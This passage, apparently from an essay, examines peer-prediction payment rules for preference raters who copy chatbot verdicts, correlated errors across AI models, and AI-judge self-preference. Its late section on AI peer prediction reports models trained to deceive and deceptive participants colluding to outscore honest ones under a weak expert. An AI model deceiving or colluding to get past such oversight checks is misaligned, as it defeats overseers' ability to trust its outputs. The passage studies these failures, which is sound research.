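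Raters' beliefs about one another also matter. A rater who is confident that nearly everyone else reads the answers has some reason to read them too, if the multiplier is high enough. That confidence is hard to maintain among contractors who, like the one who spoke to Cox, think their colleagues use AI "all the time". A requester can try to restore it with instructions. Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, note that a real surveyor would have a reason to prime people to answer truthfully. Many raters would probably comply out of conscience. But a requester can't guarantee that honesty pays best because, as Lehmann points out, this is true only if everyone else is honest and the rule's other assumptions are met.

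### Asking for the cheap answer as well

Kong and Schoenebeck accept that a rule can't distinguish the careful signal if raters send only one label. They propose having raters report the low-effort signals separately and paying more for the high-effort one. A student grading an essay would judge its quality and could also report what someone who had looked only at the grammar or the length would say.

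The guarantees assume that people who put in more effort know what people who put in less would say. The expert who answers Maine also knows that most people will say Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck formalize this as a hierarchy of ways of judging, in which one method ranks above another if carrying it out requires also carrying out the lower one. For example, a grader who has judged the quality of an essay has necessarily seen its grammar and length.

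Each layer earns pay only for what it adds to the layers below. Write I for mutual information and α for the weight that the requester gives a layer:

$$\text{pay} = \sum_{\text{layers } m} \alpha_m \, I\big(\text{rater's reports};\ \text{peer's report on } m \,\big|\, \text{peer's reports on lower layers}\big)$$

The vertical bar means "given". If a peer's reports on grammar and length predict their report on quality, the quality report adds no information, and a rater earns nothing on that layer for matching it.

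In the worked example, good essays are usually well written, but length is unrelated to quality. Graders judge length correctly every time, writing 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. We can calculate from these figures how often two graders would agree.

| Layer | Two graders agree | Total effort to reach this layer | New information for a full reader | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 1 | 0.6931 | close to 0 |
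| Writing | 82% | 2 | 0.2259 | 0.56 |
| Quality | 58% | 5 | 0.0115 | 424 |

Ordinary CA would pay 0.50 for reporting length, 0.32 for writing and 0.08 for quality, the reverse of what the teacher wants. Paying for total information would hardly be better, because a grader who skims for length and writing supplies nearly 99% of the information a full reader does. With the layered weights, a full reader earns 5.00 and a skimmer 1.86. The effort figures in the table are for the two quickest of the ten graders, whose pay just covers their effort if they read fully and falls short of it if they skim. The other eight need 10 units of effort to judge quality, so they don't attempt it. The rule needs at least two graders who find full reading worthwhile, because a full reader's top-layer report has to be compared with another full reader's.

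Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with suitable weights, each rater does best by choosing the level of effort that suits their own costs and reporting honestly, if they expect the others to do the same. The weakness in practice is that the weight of 424 multiplies a very small quantity. An error of 0.005 in estimating that quantity would change the pay by more than 2, which is more than a skimmer's entire earnings.

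For preference labels, a rater could submit their own choice as the top layer and the AI's verdict as the lower one. A copier would have only the verdict to submit and would earn little. But an AI's verdict doesn't fit the hierarchy well, because a rater who reads two answers learns which is longer without learning what ChatGPT would say about them. In the running example, a careful rater who assumes the AI shares their opinion predicts its verdict correctly on only 65% of pairs. The rater could ask the AI in seconds, but a rater who sees the verdict before choosing may defer to it, so the requester would have to record the rater's own choice first.

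An AI may also catch a factual error that a conscientious reader misses. Careful judgement therefore doesn't always include the information in an AI's verdict, though it does include what a rater would learn from a glance at the grammar.

The most serious gap is low-effort signals that the requester hasn't listed. A copier with two chatbots could report one verdict as the AI's and the other as their own. If other copiers did the same, their "own" choices would agree more than the first chatbot's verdict could explain, and the top layer would pay them for that agreement. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge a similar failure when careless raters collude on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), which Schoenebeck wrote with Fang-Yi Yu, calls the layered approach "a partial solution".

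Kong and Schoenebeck also suggest that a requester could use machine learning to produce the lower layer, so raters wouldn't have to report it. Zhang and colleagues develop a related idea for AI copying, but they drop the hierarchy and assume that the requester has collected some AI answers of its own.

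## What happened when these rules were tried on people and real data?

Honest work and blind agreement can both be equilibria of the same rule, so we can't predict from theory alone which one people will settle on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list three experiments in which people answered honestly and one in which they colluded.

### A game about Halloween candy

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) observed the collusion in a game played by nearly 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers. A group of players visits a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately receives one candy and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check these claims, so he pays players by comparing them.

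Players first had to pass a quiz on the rules. They stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds and couldn't talk, but they saw the payment table and a summary of earlier claims. They were paid a fixed $1 plus a bonus equal to their average earnings per round.

In the first version, two players who both claimed M&M's got $1.50 each, two who both claimed gummy bears got $1.20 each, and players whose claims didn't match got $0.10 or $0.30. If everyone else is honest, a player who gets a gummy bear would average about $0.90 by admitting it and $0.57 by claiming M&M's. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but players earn much more if they all always claim M&M's.

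| Payment rule | Average if all are honest | If all make the same claim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of groups ended on "always M&M's", at most 5% on honesty |
| Both matches pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended on "always gummy bears", under 4% on honesty |
| Four players, with no equilibrium where all claim the same candy | About $0.90 | $0.80 | No group ended on honesty |
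| Four players, with low pay for unanimous claims | $0.50 | $0.15 | No group ended on honesty |
| Flat $0.90, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two thirds of players were honest throughout |

In the second version, neither candy paid better, but gummy bears were slightly more common (55%), and players used this to coordinate. The two four-player versions made unanimous claims unprofitable, so most groups stopped making them, but the groups still weren't honest. In the third version, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated table rewarded.

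The flat-pay result doesn't show that requesters should pay raters a flat fee. Players could tell the truth about a candy without effort, but comparing responses carefully takes effort, and a preference rater on flat pay earns the same for skimming. Players on flat pay also saw nobody else's claims, so the payment rule may not explain the whole difference.

### Counting cameras with a misleading hint

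*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) used a more tedious task. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd. The correct count was 34, but some workers read that images like this one contained 60 on average. The researchers ran each version in two batches of 50 tasks and measured how far the workers' average count was from 34.

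The proposed rule, the *peer truth serum*, pays more for a match on an unusual answer. In theory, the payment is a constant divided by how common the answer is. Workers saw a simpler version that paid one cent for matching another worker near the expected average and six cents for matching anywhere else.

| Payment | Error without a hint | Error with the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat $0.05 | 1.1 | 5.6 |
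| $0.01, plus $0.04 for a "reasonable" count | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| $0.01, plus $0.04 for matching another worker | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| $0.01, plus the peer truth serum bonus | Not tested | 0.8 |
| Bayesian truth serum | 7.2 | 11.7 |

The peer truth serum almost eliminated the effect of the hint. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the lower advertised pay attracted different workers. When the researchers offered a flat one cent, the error with the hint was 2.8, about half the error at five cents. The results are also for the average count, in which individual mistakes can cancel out.

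The Bayesian truth serum did worst, probably because it confused people, and a rule can't reward effort effectively if raters don't understand what earns the reward. The share of workers who found the task difficult rose from 9% to 28.5%.

This hint is the closest thing in these experiments to a shared AI suggestion. Workers' counts moved towards 60 without clustering there, so they didn't simply copy the hint, and their behavior looks more like over-trust than shirking. Faltings and colleagues could also set the payments to counter the hint because they had written it. A requester who doesn't know which AI raters consult doesn't have that advantage.

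### Testing the rule or testing the message

In many apparently successful trials, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but never showed them how the payment worked. Lehmann calls this the *intimidation method* in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. He concludes that the message reliably makes answers more accurate, but that these trials provide little evidence about the payment rules themselves.

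One of Lehmann's examples is a 2013 experiment by Weaver and Prelec on promises to donate money. People who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings, while those answering hypothetically said they would give 77%. With the message, the hypothetical figure fell to 47%. Lehmann also describes a study in which workers judged the quality of online content more accurately with the message than under a proper scoring rule. Gao, Mao and colleagues cite a survey that used the Bayesian truth serum, in which psychologists admitted to questionable research practices more often than a control group did. They didn't see the details of the scoring either.

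Showing people their scores has had mixed effects. Weaver and Prelec showed participants real and invented names and asked which they recognised. In one trial, participants saw their running score but weren't told that honesty paid, and they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. In another experiment, participants earned more for reporting heads or high dice rolls. Telling them that honesty paid reduced false reports, but showing them live scores added little.

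Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, whose 2025 experiment is also in Lehmann's review, explained the payments to participants in full and measured effort directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one. They could draw a marble from the true box as evidence, but each draw required an extra, unpaid task. Participants who earned money by betting on other people's answers did more of these tasks than those on flat pay, though fewer than those who bet on the true answer. Effort also made their guesses more accurate. This is good evidence that paying people by comparing their answers can motivate work, at least when nobody offers them a ready-made answer.

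There is less evidence about correlated agreement (CA). Lehmann describes a forecasting experiment that based some participants' pay partly on a version of CA, but every group predicted worse than random guessing, so the experiment can't show whether CA improves accuracy. He also reports that a version of the peer truth serum slightly improved students' grading in a real class.

### Why did some people collude?

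In the candy game, players who understood the payments colluded, but their understanding can't be the only reason, because Baillon and colleagues' participants also had a full explanation and worked harder. The candy game combined an explicit payment table with a fixed group, many rounds to learn in, and only two possible claims, either of which players could coordinate on. Faltings and colleagues object that such repeated play is far from normal crowd work. Their own workers each counted objects in one image and couldn't watch their peers' answers converge.

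Preference raters have some of the conditions that helped the candy players. They label many pairs, choose between two options, and have a strong reason to learn what earns more. Withholding other raters' labels would make it harder for them to settle on "always A". Reshuffling players every round, which Gao, Mao and colleagues suggested for a future experiment, would also make it harder. Neither change would stop raters from coordinating through an AI.

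The experiments described here show that people can find a profitable shared answer without talking, and that a well-chosen payment can reduce the influence of a known hint. None of them tested AI copying, so they don't show how many raters would copy an AI under CA, or whether a higher multiplier would stop them. Later tests with simulated copiers measure whether a score can detect such raters, not whether it changes their behaviour.

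### When luck outweighs effort

Even if nobody colludes, a rule that pays careful raters more on average can pay a particular careful rater less than a lazy one. Much of a rater's score depends on which peers the requester happens to choose and whether those peers make mistakes.

Suppose two raters in the running example each share 50 pairs with careful peers. One reads everything and matches the peers on 34 pairs on average, while the other reads half and matches on 29.5. Each count typically varies by more than three matches, so the rater who reads half could still score higher. The CA deduction is 50% for both, so it doesn't change their ranking.

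| Other rater's strategy | Chance of matching a careful peer | Chance of outscoring a careful rater over 50 pairs | Over 500 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at random | 50% | About 2.5% | Almost 0% |
| Reads half, guesses on the rest | 59% | About 15% | About 0.1% |
| Copies the AI | 65% | About 34% | About 15% |

These figures assume that the requester averages the deduction over many penalty questions. If the requester instead uses one pair of penalty questions per shared pair, the chances over 50 shared pairs rise to about 9%, 24% and 39%. The copier is hardest to outscore because careful work earns only slightly more than copying. A careful rater would need more than 1,300 shared pairs to outscore a copier 95% of the time.

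Comparing each label with several peers' labels reduces this noise. A careful rater matches the majority label of three careful peers about 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a single peer. The chance that someone who reads half the pairs comes out ahead over 50 pairs falls from about 15% to 8%. However, the requester has to buy two extra labels for each shared pair.

### Do payments measure the quality of work?

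*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) defines measurement integrity as how reliably a rule's payments reflect the quality of each person's reports. It studies students who grade one another's assignments, where an unfair score for one student is an obvious problem even if the rule is fair on average.

The researchers simulated classes of 500 students, who each graded four submissions per assignment from 0 to 10. The simulated students differed in effort and in how generously they graded, but all reported honestly. Because the researchers had generated the true grades, they could check whether students whose grades were closer to the truth earned higher scores. One of their measures was the AUC, here the chance that a student with above-median accuracy scored higher than one below the median. They repeated the tests on more than 10,000 real peer grades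 from four semesters of a university algorithms course between 2017 and 2019.

One of the simplest rules measured quality best. It penalises students by the squared distance between their grade and the average grade for that submission. With enough assignments, its payments tracked accuracy almost perfectly in the simulation. Most peer prediction rules did much worse, and CA did worse than output agreement in both the simulation and the real data. Without major changes, the determinant rule would have paid everyone zero, because with 11 possible grades it needs two students to share at least 22 questions, far more than they normally would.

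Burrell and Schoenebeck then tested how easily students could raise their rank by misreporting. In simulated classes of 100, they switched one honest student to another strategy and recalculated everyone's payments. The squared-distance rule measures honest graders accurately, but it also rewards *hedging* toward the average grade, which worked well in these simulations. If the average grade is 7 and a student thinks an essay deserves a 3, reporting a 5 brings them closer to what other graders are likely to say.

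No rule came first on both tests, but adding a statistical model of how students grade improved the balance between them. The model estimates each grader's generosity and reliability, then calculates how much more likely two grades are to occur on the same submission than on different ones. One version, based on the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of information, gave students almost nothing to gain from any strategy tested and still measured quality fairly well. It was especially useful after only a few assignments, when the other rules had little data.

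The comparison between rules may look different for preference labels. A rater who chooses between A and B can't hedge with a middle answer, and CA with two balanced answers is matching minus a constant. The lack of data is a more general problem. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes ran simulations on three million peer assessments from the online course platform edX, and connected variable scores with unfairness, risk aversion and difficulty learning from feedback. Burrell and Schoenebeck left low-effort signals for future work, so a rule that ranks high in their comparison can't necessarily separate careful graders from copiers.

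### Paying by rank

Noise also creates a practical problem because a requester usually can't collect money from a rater whose score falls below zero, a constraint economists call *limited liability*. Instead of adding a constant to every payment, the requester can hold a tournament, which uses scores only to rank raters for fixed prizes.

Suppose two raters in the running example each share 50 pairs with careful peers, and the higher scorer wins $110. If both read everything, each wins half the time and earns $55 on average for $50 of effort. A rater who guesses on every pair wins about 3% of the time and averages $3.50. One who reads half the pairs wins about 17% of the time and averages $19 for $25 of effort. Careful work therefore earns the most after subtracting effort, about $5 on average. Nobody can owe money, but half of all careful raters get nothing.

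Fixed prizes also remove one reward for mass copying, because the requester pays $110 however high the scores rise, but copying still saves each rater $50 of effort. A lone copier facing a careful rival and careful peers wins about 37% of the time and earns an average of $41 for almost no work. The prize would have to be about $400 to make careful work pay better than copying. If the rival and the peers all copy, a rater who reads every answer will almost never win.

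## Do different AI models give raters the same wrong answers?

The calculations so far are for copiers who all ask the same AI. In practice, one rater may use ChatGPT, another Claude and a third Gemini. If these models made unrelated mistakes, copying would lose much of its advantage. In the running example, two AIs that each match the majority preference on 75% of pairs and err independently would agree with each other on only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²). Raters who copied different AIs would average 0.125 under correlated agreement (CA), while a careful rater among these copiers would average 0.15.

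Models from different companies may make the same mistakes if they have a *shared prior*, meaning similar expectations, formed in training, about what a good answer looks like. Two raters who consult different AIs could then both pick a confident but wrong answer on the same pairs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests three causes of a shared prior, but doesn't try to separate them: companies train on much of the same public internet, human feedback teaches their models similar ideas of helpfulness, and the models have similar designs.

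### Separating shared mistakes from shared accuracy

Two accurate models agree often just because both are right. *Error consistency* removes this part by comparing how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent:

$$k = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

A value of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means they always agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends the measure to questions with several wrong options and to the probabilities that models assign to each option. When each model gives only an A or a B, the extended measure reduces to this formula.

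Suppose two AIs in the running example agree on 77.5% of pairs. Both are right on 63.75% and both are wrong on 13.75%, compared with 6.25% if their mistakes were independent. Their error consistency is (0.775 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375, or 0.4.

| Where two copiers get their verdicts | Error consistency | Both miss the majority preference | They agree | CA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs with independent mistakes | 0 | 6.25% | 62.5% | 0.125 |
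| Two somewhat similar AIs | 0.2 | 10% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Two more similar AIs | 0.4 | 13.75% | 77.5% | 0.275 |
| The same AI | 0.87 | 22.5% | 95% | 0.45 |

A careful rater among copiers averages 0.15 in every row. Copying therefore scores higher than reading once error consistency passes about 0.07, even ignoring the effort it saves. Once error consistency passes about 0.15, universal copying also scores higher than universal honesty, which averages 0.18. Copiers score even higher if some of them use the same AI. With three equally popular AIs and an error consistency of 0.4, a third of copier pairs share an AI and the average score is 0.33.

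### How similar are the mistakes?

The most relevant measurements come from panels of AI judges, because these models do what a copier asks of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on three sets of 1,000 questions about how sentences relate to each other. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. On the main set, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. He converted this to an *effective number* of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and φ the average correlation:

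$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

Nine models therefore provided about as much independent evidence as two. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Human annotators also shared some mistakes, but far fewer. Their effective numbers were between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three sets.

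Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs, and got an effective number of 2.0, which implies an average correlation of about 0.44. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten openly available models judging preference pairs were worth 3.51 independent judges, which by the same formula implies a lower correlation of about 0.21. Choosing models from different families or changing the prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors.

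For two equally accurate models, this correlation is the same as error consistency. If the AIs in the running example were as similar as those in the two preference tests, raters who each copied a different one would score between 0.20 and 0.29 on average, compared with 0.18 for careful raters. The comparison is rough because real careful raters also get some of the same pairs wrong, which would raise their scores. Still, it suggests that copying would remain profitable even if raters used different chatbots.

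Larger studies used questions with definite answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same option when both are wrong.

| Models | Task | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 42% | 13% |

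Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong options are more tempting than others to both people and AI models. But choosing models from different companies reduced shared mistakes surprisingly little. In the 71-model set, two models from the same company shared only about two percentage points more of their mistakes than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés suited each of 30 jobs, which is closer to a preference judgement. Where human ratings were available, the models' departures from them were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for typical pairs from different companies.

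Results are similar on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme cases.

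Spiro's figure for forecasts is also high, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three well-known models on 568 yes-or-no questions. This figure is harder to interpret because a forecast's error is its distance from what happened, so an event that nobody could have foreseen gives even excellent forecasters the same error.

### Does similarity grow with capability?

Both large 2025 studies found that better models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for which company made each model and, where they had the data, for its design and size. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose steadily with accuracy, and the trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If this trend continues, a rater who switches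 to a better chatbot will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will match other copiers' mistakes.

Some models' errors correlate only weakly with those of other models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 questions. Most had closely matching error patterns, with an average correlation of 0.84 after adjusting for difficulty. But Claude and Gemini, which the study classes as its high-fidelity pair, had a correlation of only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 between earlier versions of the same two models, so the result may depend heavily on the task and the version.

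*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more basic objection that models may get the same questions wrong simply because those questions are hard. When its statistical model allowed questions to differ in difficulty, the correlations between AI models shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative. Kohli also adjusted for difficulty, but most of the shared error remained.

Kohli measures a question's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it, while the other study estimates difficulty from the models' own results. If most models but few people get a question wrong, that is a shared mistake under Kohli's definition but just a hard question under the other. Kohli's definition is more useful for a requester who pays by CA, because copiers gain from any mistake that their AIs share but careful people don't make.

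### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models may also write similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests 50 times. Software scored the similarity in meaning between different models' answers at 0.71 to 0.82 on average, where 1 means identical. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

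*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this software will score any two answers to the same request as similar. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above 0.8, a level the original study had treated as a sign of convergence. Real pairs of answers passed that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

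The original study also had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so their answers might have been similar too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from online workers but set them aside because they suspected that most were AI-generated. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites an experiment by Wenger and Kenett that did include people. On standard creativity tests, models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

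This evidence is less direct than Kohli's, because models that write similar answers may still judge answers differently. Jiang and colleagues also studied judgement, using 25 human ratings for each answer or pair of answers. Reward models and AI judges followed people's average ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or the raters disagreed. A copied label is therefore least reliable on close calls, where a requester has the most to learn from real people.

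### Do people come to judge like their chatbots?

Raters could also give AI-like labels without copying, if regular use of chatbots changed what they prefer. This would affect many people, since *Tailored to you* (2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults reported using AI every day. Schroeder and colleagues found that raters move towards a suggestion on the screen, but a change in preferences would have to last after the suggestion was gone.

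In some experiments, working with a biased AI affected people's judgements even after they stopped using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images in a simulated medical task with help from an AI that made a systematic error. After the help ended, they kept making more errors than unassisted people, and in two of the three experiments they repeated the AI's specific mistake. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people who judged whether groups of faces looked sad or happy also became more biased after working with a biased AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning reduced the effect.

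The evidence on values is more mixed. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot. Their judgements shifted towards the chatbot's position, and the shift was larger two weeks later. However, the researchers had instructed this chatbot to persuade, and a control chatbot without that instruction did not shift people's judgements. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that conversations with language models shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. In a month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people's agreement with the AI during conversations rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, but their judgements outside those conversations may not have changed.

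The best evidence against convergence comes from people who had rated chatbots. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 people two years after they first rated AI answers and described how they wanted AI to behave. The share who used AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% still endorsed what they had written in 2023. However, people may endorse their past statements to stay consistent, even if their choices between two particular answers have changed.

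Spiro looked for AI's influence on a forecasting site, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers the AI models would have given, but no more than one would expect from people learning the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were skilled, so they had little reason to defer to a chatbot. Spiro also found that people's errors across five topics already resembled the models' before ChatGPT existed, so some of the similarity between human and AI judgement may have originated with people.

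Familiarity with AI wording can also make people like it less. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), readers slightly preferred (52.4% to 47.6%) text with more of the words that human feedback had probably taught models to overuse. The preference reversed when the text contained "nuanced", perhaps because readers associated that word with AI.

If raters' tastes do converge, the resulting labels are honest, and no payment rule should penalise them. But these labels will also agree more often with copied ones, which makes copiers harder to find.

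### How copied labels can return to the model

Suppose some raters copy a chatbot from the same family as the model they are helping to train, or one with similar preferences. The developer then gets those preferences back, labelled as human, and trains the next model on them. An AI judge with the same preferences may then rate the new model as better.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Some raters copy an AI's verdict | Measured for written work, inferred for preference labels |
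| AI judges favour answers from related or similar models | Measured |
| Copied labels move the reward model towards the AI's tastes | Inferred from how developers fit reward models |
| The newly trained chatbot moves further towards those tastes | Inferred |
| An AI judge approves of the change | Inferred from the measured bias of AI judges |

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges from all four model families tested favoured their own family's answers. Goel and colleagues found that the bias extends to unrelated models that make similar mistakes. They had nine judges mark answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. One Qwen judge passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks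 to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

AI judges' preferences can differ widely from people's. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred short stories from reasoning models 55.2% of the time, while a panel of AI judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the human figure corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.21. If 5% of the labels came from raters who copied such a panel, the fitted difference would rise to about 0.30. If 20% did, it would rise to about 0.57, and the reward model would treat a slight human preference as a fairly strong one.

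None of these studies followed copied labels through a full round of training, so the size of the overall effect is unknown. It would be small if few raters copied or if the copied AI's preferences were close to people's. It could grow if raters consulted each new model when labeling data for the next one.

### Peer prediction among AI models

Developers could also apply peer prediction to the models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use it to evaluate and train language models without an answer key. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. A separate and often much weaker model, the *expert*, estimates how likely one participant was to give its answer. It then estimates this again after seeing another participant's answer, and that second participant earns the improvement:

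$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

Here the source is the participant being scored, and the target is the participant whose answer the expert predicts. As in Miller and colleagues' rule, an answer scores higher if it leads to a better forecast of someone else's answer.

If all participants and experts share the same prior about how answers relate to each other, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. Qiu and colleagues regard a fully shared prior as unrealistic, so they prove a second, weaker theorem for models with different priors. Under this theorem, honesty is very likely to be an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying, but it isn't guaranteed to have the highest payoff.

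The second theorem requires many participants and many experts, with each one's prior drawn independently from the same population. It also limits how much the priors may differ. A tighter limit on the possible gain from lying requires more participants and experts. A large and varied pool helps because a lie designed to fit one model's prior won't fit most of the others.

The training experiment was much smaller, using four copies of one Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, and a single expert with about a sixtieth as many parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. Retraining restored most of its lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. In separate tests, weak experts were better at telling honest participants from deceptive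 ones when the participants were much larger than the expert, including when the participants came from different model families.

Collusion remained a problem. With one choice of expert, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up two of the four participants. A smaller expert sometimes still favoured honesty when three of the four were deceptive. Results also varied by subject, with a correlation between average score and average accuracy of 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities. Many preference pairs are more like humanities questions than mathematics questions.

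Raters who rely on a few similar chatbots would probably violate the independence requirement. Forty raters who consult three chatbots bring only three AI priors. Even if each rater used a different AI, forty models with the correlations measured on preference pairs would be equivalent to only about two to four independent judges. That calculation concerns mistakes rather than priors, so it only suggests how far a real group might fall short of independence. The pool of raters would also no longer be varied enough to make its answers hard to anticipate, since a rater could ask one popular chatbot and learn what many other raters are likely to say.

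## Can a requester pay only for what the AI could not have said?

If many raters copy a popular chatbot, the requester can ask it the same questions and learn roughly what those raters will submit. Agreement between raters is not evidence of effort if the requester could have predicted it from the chatbot's answers, so the requester can deduct the predictable agreement and pay only for the rest.

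The layered rule that Kong and Schoenebeck proposed for essay grading works the same way. If lazy graders give a high grade to every essay without typos, their grades match as often on different essays in that group as on the same essay, so agreement within the group earns them nothing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) use an AI's answers in place of typos in their rule, *conditioned CA*, which appears in *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, the NeurIPS version of their paper.

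### Comparing labels within groups

For preference labels, the requester scores a rater as follows:

1. Ask an AI to label the answer pairs, or some of them.
2. Put the pairs on which the AI chose A in one group and those on which it chose B in another.
3. For each pair in a group that the rater labelled, choose at random a peer who labelled it too. Add 1 if their labels match.
4. Choose another pair from the same group that this peer labelled. Subtract 1 if the peer's label there matches the rater's label on the first pair.
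5. Average the results within each group, then combine the groups in proportion to how often the AI gave each answer.

The important change from ordinary correlated agreement (CA) is that the penalty question in step 4 has to come from the same group. With more than two possible answers, the requester also needs a separate delta matrix for each answer the AI can give, so a five-point scale requires five matrices with 25 entries each. Zhang and colleagues pool all raters' labels to estimate these matrices, because any two raters share too few questions. Pooling assumes that raters are alike.

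In the running example, take 100 pairs on which the AI chose A. The majority prefers A on 75 of them. Two careful raters, each right 80% of the time, will on average label them like this:

| | Pairs | Both choose A | Both choose B | They differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority prefers A | 75 | 48 | 3 | 24 |
| Majority prefers B | 25 | 1 | 16 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 49 | 19 | 32 |

They match on 68 pairs, as before. But each rater now chooses A on 65 of the 100, so their labels on different pairs from this group would match with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or 54.5%. The score is 0.68 − 0.545 = 0.135. The other group is a mirror image and gives the same score.

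Within this group, choosing B means rejecting the AI's verdict. Two careful raters both reject it on 19% of pairs, compared with 12.25% if their rejections were unrelated. The rule rewards raters for separately finding the same pairs on which people disagree with the AI.

If the AI matches the majority preference with probability a and careful raters do so with probability p, the careful raters' average score is

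$$2a(1-a)(2p-1)^2$$

The factor (2p − 1)² reflects the raters' accuracy, and a(1 − a) reflects how uncertain the majority preference remains once the requester knows the AI's verdict. With a = 0.75 and p = 0.8, the formula gives 2 × 0.1875 × 0.36 = 0.135. If the AI were no better than a coin flip (a = 0.5), the formula would give 0.18, the ordinary CA score.

### What copying still earns

A rater who submitted exactly the answers the requester got from the AI would give the same label to every pair in a group. Their labels would match a peer's equally often on the bonus and penalty questions, so the rater would score zero on average.

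Real copiers ask the AI themselves and sometimes get a different answer from the requester's. In the running example, a copier's label matches the requester's AI answer on 95% of the pairs in each group, so two copiers' labels on different pairs in the same group match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Their labels match on 95% of the pairs they share, so each copier's average score is 0.95 − 0.905 = 0.045, a tenth of their score under ordinary CA.

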